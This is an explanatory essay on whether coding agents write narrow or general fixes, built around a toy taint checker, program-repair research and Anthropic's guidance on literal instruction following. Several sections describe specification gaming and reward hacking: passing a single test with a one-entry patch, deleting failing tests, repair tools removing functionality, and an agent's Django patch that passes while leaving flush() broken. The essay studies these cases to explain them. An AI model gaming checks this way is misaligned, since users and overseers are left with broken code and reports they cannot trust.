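# Do coding agents fix the whole pattern or only the example they were given?

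## The request, the example and the rule behind it

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a repository over many steps. Cursor and Claude Code are familiar examples. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acts on files only through a separate program. The model outputs structured text that names a tool and its arguments. An ordinary deterministic program carries out the call, then runs the model again with the tool's output added to its input. This cycle repeats until the model replies to the user instead of calling another tool. When the task is to fix a bug, the agent spends most cycles searching for the relevant function, opening files, changing lines and running tests.

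Users usually show an agent a single case that went wrong, such as an error message, a bad output or a failing test, and seldom give it a full specification. That case is the given example. It usually falls under a broader rule, which the user may have stated fully, partly or not at all. The intended class is the set of all cases the rule covers, including the given example. A narrow fix repairs the given example but leaves other members of the class broken. A general fix handles the whole class and changes nothing outside it. An over-broad fix also changes cases the rule doesn't cover.

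### A checker with two tables

Security tooling is a useful example because the rule fits in one sentence and a patch can apply it too narrowly or too broadly. Taint analysis is a program check that follows data from untrusted sources to sensitive operations. *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* (Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual terms. A source is a point where untrusted data enter the program, such as a web form. A sink is an operation that hostile data can exploit, such as a database query. A sanitizer is a function or test whose output counts as safe whatever the input, and propagation rules describe how taint passes from an operation's inputs to its outputs. The analyser marks the data at each source, follows the mark through assignments and calls, and reports a problem if the mark reaches a sink without passing a sanitizer.

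Function calls are difficult to analyse. When the analyser reaches `x = f(y)`, it has to determine whether `x` is tainted, either by reading the body of `f` or by looking `f` up in a table written beforehand. If it can do neither, it needs a default.

Here is a toy version of such a checker. Flagging a call means treating its result as untrusted, so the checker warns if that result reaches a query.

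```python
TRUSTED   = {"len", "int", "escape"}
UNTRUSTED = {"input", "read_request"}

def flagged(name):
    return name in UNTRUSTED
```

The last line sets a default that is easy to overlook. Any name missing from `UNTRUSTED` counts as safe, including names nobody has considered. A user notices that the result of `load_profile()`, a function in neither table, reaches a database query without a warning. The user reports this to a coding agent and asks it to make the checker treat unknown function calls as untrusted.

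Four patches would each resolve the complaint about `load_profile`. Patch A adds `load_profile` to the untrusted table. Patch B leaves the table unchanged and also flags every name that starts with `load_`. Patch C flags every call that is not in the trusted table. Patch D flags every call. Ten calls are enough to tell the patches apart: five unknown calls (`load_profile`, `load_orders`, `fetch_token`, `decode_blob` and `send_report`), the two known untrusted calls and the three known trusted calls. The checker should flag the seven unknown or untrusted calls and pass the three trusted ones.

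| Version | Unknown calls right (of 5) | Known untrusted right (of 2) | Known trusted right (of 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A: add `load_profile` to the table | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B: flag names starting with `load_` | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C: flag whatever is not trusted | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| D: flag everything | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All four patches pass a test that checks only `load_profile`, because that test constrains the checker only on that call. The size of the edit doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart either, because each patch changes about one line.

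Patches B and D both total seven, but for opposite reasons, so the total alone is a poor guide to what went wrong. Input coverage, the share of inputs in the intended class that the changed code handles correctly, is more informative. Patch A covers one unknown call in five and patch B covers two, while C and D cover all five. Input coverage therefore separates the narrow patches, A and B, from the others, but distinguishing C from D requires looking at calls outside the class. D wrongly flags one of those calls, `escape`, which a programmer would use to clean the data, so anyone who responds to a warning by using `escape` gets the same warning again.

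Patch B generalises from the example, but it uses the wrong property. It checks how the name is spelled, while the user's rule depends on what the tables contain. It catches `load_orders` by luck. If somebody later adds a harmless `load_constants` to the trusted table, B will flag that too, so it is both too narrow and too broad. A score of this kind depends on which calls are chosen, and none of the ten reveals this problem.

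### One default, several places

So far, the default has been in a single line. Larger checkers tend to make the same decision in several places, because programs can call a function in several ways. Code can call `load_profile()` directly, call it as a method (`db.load_profile()`), or store it in a variable and call that. Suppose the toy checker handles these three forms in three branches, each with its own copy of the old default. The relevant measure is now site coverage, the share of places in the codebase needing the change that received it. An agent that applies patch C only to the branch for direct calls has a site coverage of one third.

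Running the ten calls in all three forms gives thirty cases. Patch C, applied at one site, gets all ten direct calls right and, as before the patch, five in each of the other two forms, or twenty in total. If the three branches share one untrusted table, patch A gets six right in each form, or eighteen in total. C scores slightly higher, but in the other two forms it lets through `db.load_profile()`, the function the user complained about, while A catches it. A patch can therefore express exactly the right rule and still leave the reported function broken in another part of the program.

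Some working tools treat similar cases unevenly in this way, though not necessarily because of a careless patch. Pysa is a taint analyser for Python that relies on the Pyre type checker. According to Pyre's *Debugging False Positives and False Negatives*, when Pysa does not have a function's code, it assumes that taint passes from the arguments to the return value. But when a program calls a method on an object of unknown type, Pysa cannot tell where the call leads, and it loses the flow. Pysa is therefore cautious about one kind of missing information and permissive about a closely related kind. A user who reports a missed flow of the second kind may well believe that Pysa already applies the cautious rule.

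Human security teams had problems with both input coverage and site coverage well before coding agents existed. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, examined the 24 zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers use before a fix exists) that defenders caught in use that year. Writing for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, she called a patch correct if it rules out every way of exploiting the bug, and comprehensive if it is applied everywhere it is needed. These criteria are close to input coverage and site coverage, respectively. She found that six of the 24 were near copies of publicly disclosed bugs, and that vendors often blocked only the path the sample exploit had used.

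Her most striking case is a bug in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine. The engine's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program has finished with, did not track certain variables, so a script could keep using memory that had already been freed. Attackers exploited this bug four times in about two years. One exploit reached it through the `arguments` array inside a sorting callback. A later variant used a JSON callback instead of the sorting callback, and the last of the four used a named argument instead of the array. One of the patches Microsoft released between these exploits did not stop the exploit that had prompted it.

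Stone (2022) repeated the call for correct and comprehensive fixes the following year. iTnews' *Poor patching creates easy zero-day vulnerability reuse* (2022) reports her finding that better patching and regression tests could have prevented nine of the year's first 18 zero-days. These figures cover only bugs that attackers exploited, so they leave out the patches that worked. They show that skilled people under pressure write narrow fixes, but not how often, so they provide no rate to compare with an agent's.

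### What "unknown" covers, and what caution costs

Patch C scores ten out of ten because, in the toy example, "unknown" means absent from both tables. A user could instead mean that a call is unknown only if its source code is unavailable. The definition of `load_profile` may be in the same repository, where a better checker could read it. Under that meaning, patch C flags too many calls, because it flags every small in-house helper missing from the tables.

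Code analysers differ in which function calls they treat as opaque. Semgrep, which makes a widely used code scanner of the same name, calls a function opaque when the scanner can't access its definition. The free Community Edition analyses one function at a time, so every function call is opaque. The paid edition follows data from one function into another, so an opaque call might be one into a third-party library. A user's request about opaque calls would therefore cover every call in the Community Edition but far fewer in the paid edition.

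Ghebremichael and colleagues distinguish two further situations, which they met while building SemTaint, a system that uses language models to fill gaps in GitHub's CodeQL analyser for JavaScript. In the first, the code is present but CodeQL cannot work out which function a call will run. Their running example is a 320-line markdown parser that picks its rendering function using a text key computed while the program runs. Such a call needs a link to the right function, after which CodeQL can read the function's body. In the second, the call goes to an outside library, whose code CodeQL does not analyse by default. This call needs a summary, a short statement of whether taint passes from the arguments to the result.

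Neither situation is rare. Across 938 JavaScript packages with about 2.8 million call sites, CodeQL could not confidently identify the target of 59.7% of calls. After the researchers set aside the calls that CodeQL's built-in rules already handle, 49.9% remained. The default that looks like a corner case in the toy checker would therefore determine how an analyser for JavaScript treats roughly half the calls.

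The other word in the request, "untrusted", has the same problem. By default, Semgrep and Pysa assume that an unknown function passes on any taint it receives, but `load_profile()` takes no arguments, so it has no taint to pass on. The user wants a stronger rule that treats every unknown call as a source of taint. Whether to trust stored data is also a policy choice. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin* describes threat models, which are groups of sources that a team can switch on or off. Data from the network are untrusted by default, but database reads belong to a separate local group that a team has to enable. If `load_profile` reads a row from a database, an engineer used to CodeQL could reasonably think the checker is right not to report it. The user's example helps here because it rules out a reading of the request that is standard practice elsewhere, in which unknown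 functions pass taint on but never create it.

Treating unknown calls as unsafe causes false alarms. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many for one kind of opaque call, the call to a language model from inside an application. They took 353 pairs of a value that a program inserts into a prompt and a dangerous operation further on, and had reviewers judge whether an attacker who controlled the value could influence the operation. Assuming that taint always passes through the call caught all 110 real flows but raised 243 false alarms, a precision of 31.2%. Because this assumption flags every pair, its precision is just the share of real flows in the sample, which would be different for ordinary library functions. For those functions too, though, the rarer the real problems are among unknown calls, the worse a strict default looks to the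 people who read its warnings.

CodeQL errs the other way. It stops tracking taint at a library call unless someone has written a model of the library, so it misses vulnerabilities. For Go, it does not look at the source of external packages at all, as GitHub's *Modeling data flow in Go libraries* explains. SemTaint tries to reduce both kinds of error. It first assumes that library calls pass taint on, runs the analysis, and then has a language model read the library code only for calls on a reported path. In the evaluation, this meant checking 449 of 6,639 library calls. SemTaint found 106 of 162 known vulnerabilities that CodeQL had missed.

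In 81 of those 106 cases, CodeQL needed only better lists of sources and sinks for the package. The other 25 needed repaired links between calls and functions, and 22 of those also needed better lists. Adding the right entries to a table, as patch A does, is therefore a legitimate way to improve an analyser. Patch A is narrow because the user asked for a change of default and it added only one entry.

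SemTaint still raises false alarms and misses some vulnerabilities. Ghebremichael and colleagues did not count false alarms on the 162 test cases. On ten further packages, the system raised 34 alerts, of which 13 were genuine. Of the 21 false alarms, ten involved data that the program had properly sanitized, and eleven involved intended behavior, such as a command-line wrapper passing user input to the shell. In a preliminary set of ten vulnerabilities, the system missed one because the language model misclassified a library call as making the data safe.

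Patch C is the general fix under one reading of the request. That reading is the natural one for a checker with two tables and five unlisted functions, but in a codebase where half the calls are unknown, the same user might revert the same patch. Researchers who score agents on whether they fixed the whole pattern must first decide which cases the request was meant to cover, and some of the errors they then record will be disagreements about which cases belong.

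### Three routes to patch A

Suppose the agent returns patch A. At least three explanations could account for how it produced the patch, and the patch alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

The agent may have misread the request as being only about `load_profile`. This is especially easy when the user writes in the singular, as in "this unknown function call should be untrusted", because patch A then fits the literal wording. An agent that misreads the request this way will describe its patch as complete, which is accurate under its own reading. If the user restates the rule as "every call that is in neither table", the agent should produce patch C.

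The agent may also have understood which class of cases to fix but been unable to write working code for it. Perhaps it tried to change the default, broke something else and fell back on the table entry. When three branches need changing, it is more likely to apply patch C in only one of them, because it never opened the file that handles method calls. Its summary may even state the user's rule correctly while the code applies that rule in only one of the three places. Restating the request would not help in this case, but naming the file it missed might.

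The remaining explanation is that the agent gamed the check. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated goal or check while defeating its purpose. It is usually called reward hacking when the thing gamed is the score that developers use to train or select the system. Suppose the repository has a failing test for `load_profile` and the agent is trying to make it pass. Adding one table entry is the easiest way to do that. If the agent is gaming the check, it should write a different patch for the same request when the test is hidden or when tests for four more unknown functions are added. A different patch doesn't prove gaming, though, because extra tests also help an agent that honestly misunderstood the request see what the user meant. It is fair to call this gaming only if there is reason to think that the agent had the rule available and could have carried it out. Otherwise,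 the agent may have just misread the request.

The causes also occur together. In a single session, an agent may understand the rule, fail twice to implement it, and then settle for whatever passes the test. It has then both lacked ability and gamed the check.

A narrow fix and specification gaming are therefore different, although people often discuss them as one. Whether a fix is narrow depends only on how the changed code behaves across the intended class, not on how the agent came to write it. Gaming depends on how the agent's work relates to a check. If patch A came from an honest misreading, it is narrow but involves no gaming. If the agent chose patch D because flagging everything is the quickest way to pass, that is gaming, even though the patch covers every input. An agent that deletes the failing test has gamed the check and fixed nothing. Running the other nine calls against a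 patch will expose A, B and D, but it will not show which of the three causes produced them. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer wording does little for an agent that already understood the request.

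## Why an example and a passing test do not settle the rule

The user's example did not rule out patch A, whatever led the agent to it. The toy checker gives a yes or no for each of ten calls, so it could behave in 2^10, or 1,024, different ways. The example requires a flag on `load_profile`, which cuts these to 512. If existing tests also fix the answers for the five calls whose names are in the tables, 16 remain, one for each way of treating the other four unknown calls. Those tests would rule out patch D, but not A, B or C. The full number of possible checkers is higher than 16, since two that agree on all ten names can disagree about an eleventh.

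Philosophers call this underdetermination. The evidence fits several hypotheses, so anyone who picks one has relied on something besides the evidence. For a coding agent, that could be the wording of the request, the code around the bug, or habits from training.

### Learning a rule from examples

Researchers in programming by example have had to specify how to choose among programs that fit the same examples, because their software must pick one to run. *Programming by Examples* (Gulwani and Jain, 2019) describes the task as generating the program a user intends, in a small special-purpose language, from examples of what it should do.

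The most cautious way to choose is least general generalisation, which takes the most specific pattern that covers all the examples. Suppose a pattern describes a function name word by word, with each word either spelled out or left open. Given only `load_profile`, the most specific pattern is the literal name, which is patch A. Adding `load_orders` leaves the second word open and gives `load_*`, which is patch B. Adding `fetch_token` leaves the first word open too and gives `*_*`, which matches any two-word name.

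That third pattern gets all ten calls right because the five unknown functions and `read_request` have two-word names, `input` is already in the untrusted table, and the three trusted functions have one-word names. But like patch B, it is too narrow and too broad. It would miss an unlisted `render` and flag a trusted `escape_html`. If the user supplies `render` as a fourth example, the only pattern left is `*`, which flags everything and amounts to patch D.

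So the learner moves from A through B to D and never reaches C, because its patterns can describe only spelling. If the language also had the condition "in neither table", the same procedure would reach the right rule from the same four examples. It would still start with the literal name, so a user who gave only one example would get patch A.

When there are few examples, always choosing the most specific program that fits them is a poor policy. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind FlashFill, the Excel feature that completes a column after the user types an entry or two. If a cell contains "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "Lovelace" beside it, the most specific program prints "Lovelace" on every row. The user doesn't want that, so the software has to rank "copy the last word" first. Gulwani's algorithm can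 rank several solutions, and the ranking adds information that the example doesn't contain.

Na Meng, Miryung Kim and Kathryn McKinley applied the idea to code edits in two tools they built in the early 2010s, Sydit and LASE. Sydit learns from a single edit and replaces the names of variables, types and methods with placeholders, but the developer has to specify where else to apply the edit. LASE takes two or more edits, keeps the names they share, and searches for the other places itself. A tool can't determine from one example which names matter, but comparing two at least shows which ones vary.

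*Learning Syntactic Program Transformations from Examples* (Rolim, Soares and colleagues, 2016) presents Refazer, which generalises from example edits using the syntax tree, the structured form into which a compiler parses code. In one case, developers of Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, were replacing comparisons such as `m.CSharpKind() == modifier` with calls such as `m.IsKind(modifier)`. Refazer's rule kept what the edits had in common, including the method name `CSharpKind`, and allowed any expression where they differed. The developers had changed 26 places. The rule matched 689 more, and the Roslyn team confirmed that the original change should have covered them.

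Rolim and colleagues note that as many as 10^20 candidate rules may fit a set of examples. They reject choosing either the most specific rule, which tends to miss places that need the edit, or the most general, which tends to change places that don't. Their tool, Refazer, instead ranks the candidates. It ranks rules that reuse code already at the site above rules that paste in a constant, and it ranks rules higher if they check the surrounding code, but as little of it as possible. The ranking is based on the researchers' judgment about what programmers usually mean.

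Refazer learned the intended change in 83% of 59 sets of repetitive edits from three C# projects, using 2.8 examples on average. That average somewhat understates how many examples a developer would need, because the researchers could see all the edits and chose examples that covered the variations. In ten sets, Refazer made extra edits that were wrong. In one of these, the developers had changed four places and Refazer changed 200. Another failure resembles the trouble with spelling patterns, because the right edit depended on how a variable's value changed later in the program and Refazer's language could not express that.

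A stated rule gives the agent information that more examples of the same kind can't. "Treat calls in neither table as untrusted" identifies the property that matters, so it covers functions that nobody has written yet. It also implies that `escape` should still pass, which no list of missed calls would show. The agent still has to interpret the rule, as the different meanings of "unknown" showed, but it chooses between a few readings instead of between all the programs that flag `load_profile`.

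### Program repair before language models

A failing test is an executable example, so it doesn't determine the general rule either. Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem years before anyone used language models to fix bugs. Their generate-and-validate systems try many changes to a faulty program and keep one that passes every test. GenProg, one of the best known, deletes statements or copies others from elsewhere in the same program, then creates new candidates from the versions that pass the most tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

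*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined those patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Faulty test scripts had accepted them, and some of these scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. The other 18 defects each had at least one patch that gave the right output on the tests, but only two had a correct patch.

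Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Often only the failing test exercised a feature, so a patch could pass by removing that feature. In libtiff, an image library, GenProg removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened an old vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues also wrote Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, more than GenProg on both counts.

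Stronger tests can reject wrong patches, but the repair system must still be able to generate a correct one. The researchers repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that the edits GenProg could make seldom included a correct patch. Another system's possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have reached only three of those. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result on 224 Java bugs, where generated tests could change the patch but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

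Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured how far passing patches fall short. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from students in a first programming course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the researchers built the other, mostly with software, to exercise every branch of a reference solution. In the main experiment, GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, were given only the instructor's tests (the visible tests). The researchers used the other suite (the held-out tests) to judge the result. A program that passes the visible tests but fails held-out tests of the same requirement shows test overfitting.

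For both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, the median patch passed all the visible tests but only 75.0% of the held-out ones. The mean held-out pass rates were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. More complete visible test suites gave better patches. Trimming patches to their smallest working form made no measurable difference, which is some evidence against the common intuition that a small edit is less likely to be tailored to particular tests.

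In one of their cases, a student's function for the median of three numbers returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg tried to repair it using six generated tests. Only one of these had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. GenProg added a branch that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. All six tests passed, but the function now gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, where the student's original had correctly given 6. A run on the same six tests with a different random seed produced a patch that passed all seven of the instructor's tests, so the difference between the patches was due to chance.

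The students overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' patches and the tools'. The students had the requirements in plain English and could see how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves. A written rule was evidently not enough for them, though a beginner may fail a held-out test through lack of skill.

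It is uncertain how far these results apply to coding agents. GenProg could not read a bug report and had only the tests to guide it. Qi and colleagues suggest that limited test suites may suit human developers, who know what the program is for, and a coding agent that reads the request is closer to those developers than to GenProg. However, *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) also found test overfitting in repairs by language models.

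*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes two patches that pass the same test, although only one fixes the faulty method. In the web framework Django, a wrapper around an output stream had a `flush()` method that did not flush the underlying stream. The project's test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. An agent running the open model Qwen3-Coder made every write flush the stream but left `flush()` itself broken. An agent running another open model, Devstral, repaired `flush()`. The Qwen3-Coder patch also crashes on output objects that have no flush method, which the original code handled.

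Gao concludes that a decision based only on the check's outcomes must treat the two patches alike. The case involves one issue and two fairly small models, so it doesn't establish a failure rate. But the conclusion applies whenever decisions are based only on test results, as they can be in a training algorithm.

### What a reward for passing tests reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which is the score they optimize. For the checker, the true reward might be the number of calls it handles correctly, while the proxy is whether the visible tests pass. If the only visible test is the one for `load_profile`,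 patches A to D earn the same proxy reward, so training gets no signal in favor of C.

Rewarding passing patches equally pushes a model towards narrow fixes only if those fixes pass the tests more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes the narrow patch A in 30% of its attempts and patch C in 70%. A passes 95% of the time, but C passes only 60% because the model sometimes breaks another test when it changes the default. If training teaches the model to imitate its passing attempts, A's share rises to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.42), or about 40%. A second round at the same pass rates raises it to about 52%. Each round multiplies the odds of A against C by the ratio of their pass rates, here about 1.6.

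The result depends heavily on that ratio. If both patches pass equally often, the expected mix stays at 30 to 70 no matter how many rounds follow. The ratio is likely to change, since practice may make the model better at writing C. The pressure is greatest where the general fix remains hard for the model to write.

Skalse and colleagues have a stricter idea of when a proxy is unsafe. A policy is a way of behaving, and J(π) is the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy is hackable if two policies exist that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward:

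J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A tie doesn't count, so patches A to D alone don't make the single test hackable. The test becomes hackable if we add a patch that misses `load_profile` but correctly flags the other four unknown calls. That patch fails the test while A passes, even though A handles only one of the five calls.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The same reasoning applies to the checker. If the five unknown calls matter equally and the proxy counts how many tested calls are correct, the proxy is hackable with tests for one, two or three of them, because the untested calls together matter more than a single tested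 one. With tests for four, the proxy is unhackable.

That reassurance holds only for an agent that behaves the same way every time. A language model usually samples its output, so its policy is probabilistic. One policy might always fix only the tested call, averaging 1 on both scores. Another might fix both the tested call and the untested one nine times in ten, and otherwise fix nothing. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward, so the two scores again disagree about which policy is better. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that when all such probabilistic policies are available, a proxy that isn't constant is either hackable or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

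This result is weaker than it may sound, because the proof needs only one misranked pair among all possible policies, and training may never produce policies close to that pair. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) classes an outcome as reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, so the classification depends on where the model started. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. In the invented example, if the base policy is the model before this training and failed attempts fix nothing, that model gets about 2.4 of the five unknown calls right per attempt, mostly thanks to C. If training led it to write only A, it would get just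 under one right, which would be reward hacking. If the model had written only A from the start, its fixes would be just as narrow, but they would not count as reward hacking because training would not have lowered the true reward.

### What the model brings to the task

The training argument shows that narrow fixes are possible and that a reward based on visible tests need not penalise them. It doesn't show that they are common, because it leaves out what the model has already learned from a great deal of human code and discussion about code. A programmer who reads "treat unknown function calls as untrusted" would normally look for the default and change it, and a model that has learned such habits may do the same. In effect, the model ranks candidate programs by far more than Refazer's few preferences, and its ranking can take the user's sentence into account. It may therefore try Patch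 C first, even though a narrower patch would pass the test.

Programmers don't always apply the general rule, however. The vendors in Stone's review often blocked only the path that an attacker had used, and a model trained on such patches could have learned to do the same. A model's prior knowledge probably helps most with familiar rules that programmers usually state and apply in full, and least with a convention peculiar to one codebase.

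The two accounts make different predictions. If training pressure is the main cause of narrow fixes, a model should write more of them after test-based training than before it, even when the request states the rule. The increase should be largest on tasks where it is hard to write a general fix that passes the existing tests. Clearer requests should help only a little.

If prior knowledge dominates, the same training should leave the share of narrow fixes about the same, or lower it as the model gets better at writing general fixes. The remaining narrow fixes should occur mostly in requests that give an example without stating the rule, and adding a sentence that states it should remove most of them.

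## What model developers report about literal reading and special-casing

Model developers are well placed to check some of those predictions, because they train the models and see how customers use them. They publish what they learn mainly in prompting guides and system cards. Prompting guides describe how a particular model tends to behave and how customers should word requests for it, and they are the main source on how far a model extends an instruction. System cards accompany new models and describe the tests the developer ran on them. They are the main source on how often models cheat at coding tests.

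### Literal instruction following in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic has described literal reading most directly. It writes in *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* that its model, released in May 2026, takes prompts literally, "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", and doesn't infer requests that the user didn't make. Anthropic advises users who want an instruction applied broadly to state its scope, for example by asking for formatting to be applied to every section, not just the first.

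In the toy checker, an agent that reads requests literally would write patch A only when the user's wording singles out one call. "Treat unknown function calls as untrusted" covers the whole class, so a literal reader should write patch C. If an agent writes patch A instead, literal reading can't explain it.

It is harder to predict whether the agent will change every relevant place in the code, because the request names a class of calls but no locations. After changing the default for direct calls, the agent could treat the branch for method calls as part of the job or as a separate item that the instruction never mentioned. Anthropic's guide gives an example about the sections of a document but nothing comparable for the branches of a program.

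Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 is most literal at lower effort settings. The effort parameter has five levels, from low to max, and controls how much text the model may generate while working on a request. At low and medium, the model limits its work to what the user asked for. Anthropic recommends xhigh, the second-highest level, for coding, so teams that follow this advice should see less literal behavior than teams that choose a lower setting.

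Opus 4.8 also uses its tools substantially more at high and xhigh effort, including when it works on code. An agent that opens more files is more likely to find all three branches of the checker, however it interprets the request. So if a team raised the effort level and saw fewer narrow fixes, it wouldn't know whether the agent had interpreted the request more broadly or had just searched more of the code. The team could find out by keeping the effort level the same and adding a sentence about scope.

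Anthropic says the benefit of literal reading is precision. It suits customers who have tuned their prompts carefully, extract structured data from documents, or run the model in a pipeline and need predictable behavior. It can also suit a developer fixing a bug. Patch C would be a nuisance to someone who wanted only `load_profile` flagged because it returns text written by strangers, while the other unlisted functions are harmless helpers.

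Anthropic's advice on code review shows the drawback of literal reading most clearly. Teams often tell a reviewing model to report only serious problems. Opus 4.8 may follow this instruction more faithfully than earlier models did. It investigates just as thoroughly and finds the bugs, but leaves out those it judges not serious enough.

In an invented example, a program has ten real bugs. An older model finds six and reports them all, along with four false alarms. Opus 4.8 finds eight, judges four of them serious, and reports only those four. Recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports, falls from 60% to 40%, even though Opus 4.8 found more real bugs. Precision, the share of reports that are real bugs, rises from 60% to 100%. Anthropic describes the same pattern and warns customers not to mistake it for a loss of ability. An evaluator could make the same mistake with fixes by assuming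 that an agent that read the request literally and wrote patch A couldn't have written patch C.

Anthropic also recommends giving the task, its purpose and its constraints in the first message. When users reveal an underspecified request bit by bit, the model uses more tokens for the same work and sometimes performs worse. Many people debug this way. They report `load_profile` and get patch A, then report `load_orders` and get another table entry. They make each request clearly but never state the general rule.

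Literal reading began with the previous model, Opus 4.7, in April 2026. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a third-party migration guide, describes the change as a deliberate trade of inference for precision and reports that the model did worse than Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks with vague prompts. However, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), part of its launch material, says that the model handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6 and needs less direction.

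Both descriptions could be accurate. A literal reader would take "This unknown function call should be untrusted" to mean one call and see no ambiguity. A model can choose well between two readings once it has noticed both, and still miss that a request has a second one.

### Whether the description holds for later Claude models

Anthropic's guides for later models describe less uniform behavior. The table draws on *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, *Prompting Claude Opus 5* and the guide to Fable 5.1, and includes Opus 4.8 for comparison.

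| Model (2026) | Extending an instruction | Doing more than the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Does not carry an instruction from one item to another | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort |
| Fable 5 (June) | Follows a brief general instruction without a list of cases | Occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Same description as Opus 4.8 | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort |
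| Opus 5 (July) | No general statement, but may apply limits on review findings literally | Can add steps or use its own judgment about what the task should be |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Not among the listed differences from Fable 5 | Sometimes fixes nearby code or extends behavior the task did not mention |

The table doesn't show a steady move away from literal reading. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 came out in the same month, Fable 5 first, and Anthropic describes them quite differently. A developer therefore needs to know which model a coding agent uses, not just that it is a recent Claude model.

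Anthropic's findings about Fable 5 are encouraging, but they concern a different kind of generalisation. The company found that a short instruction to be brief worked as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid, and that a general rule about when to pause for the user made a list of cases unnecessary. In both examples, the user states a rule and the model applies it to particular cases. A developer who reports `load_profile` needs the model to infer the rule from one case. A model that is very good at applying stated rules could still need help with this.

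Giving reasons may help with that step. Anthropic says Fable 5 tends to perform better when told why the user wants something. In an example from *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's overview for all current Claude models, the user replaces "never use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Claude can then generalise from the explanation, presumably to other symbols the engine can't pronounce. For the checker, the equivalent would be to say that `load_profile` caused trouble because nobody had reviewed it, which is also true of `fetch_token`.

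The overview also recommends varied examples, so that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. The pattern learner picked up such a pattern from spelling when both of its examples began with `load_`.

Anthropic's guide describes two tendencies in Opus 5 that seem to conflict. The model may follow "only report high-severity issues" literally and report less, yet it can also widen a task by adding steps that nobody requested. It may treat a task with an explicit limit differently from one without. A request to fix `load_profile` sets no limit on the other unknown calls, so the guide doesn't indicate whether Opus 5 would write patch A or patch C, or also reorganise the tables.

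The overview has only one-line summaries for the newest models. As of November 2026, Anthropic listed literal instruction following for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, but not for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.2. The behavior may persist in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, because their summaries list differences from the previous model. If Sonnet 5.5 were as literal as Sonnet 5, there would be no difference to list. Its summary does list "initiative and scope" among the changes, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 interprets requests somewhat differently, but not whether it is more or less literal.

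Anthropic's advice for all its current models still describes some literal reading. If a user asks whether Claude can suggest some changes, it will sometimes only suggest them, even when the user wanted them made. Anthropic also tells users to ask explicitly for anything beyond what the task strictly requires.

The guides are useful evidence because Anthropic can observe far more sessions than any outside researcher. But Anthropic writes them to help customers adapt their prompts to a new model, and they cover the behaviors that most often need tuning. A tendency could disappear from the guides because customers have learned to state the scope of their requests, even if the model still reads requests the same way. Anthropic also doesn't say how often Opus 4.8 fails to extend an instruction, and its advice would be the same whether the rate were one request in fifty or one in two.

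### OpenAI on wording and intent

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Claude Opus 4.7* quotes the December 2025 version as telling models to "consider not just the literal wording but the underlying intent". *Claude Opus 4.7* compares this with Anthropic's more literal model and concludes that the two companies are converging from opposite directions.

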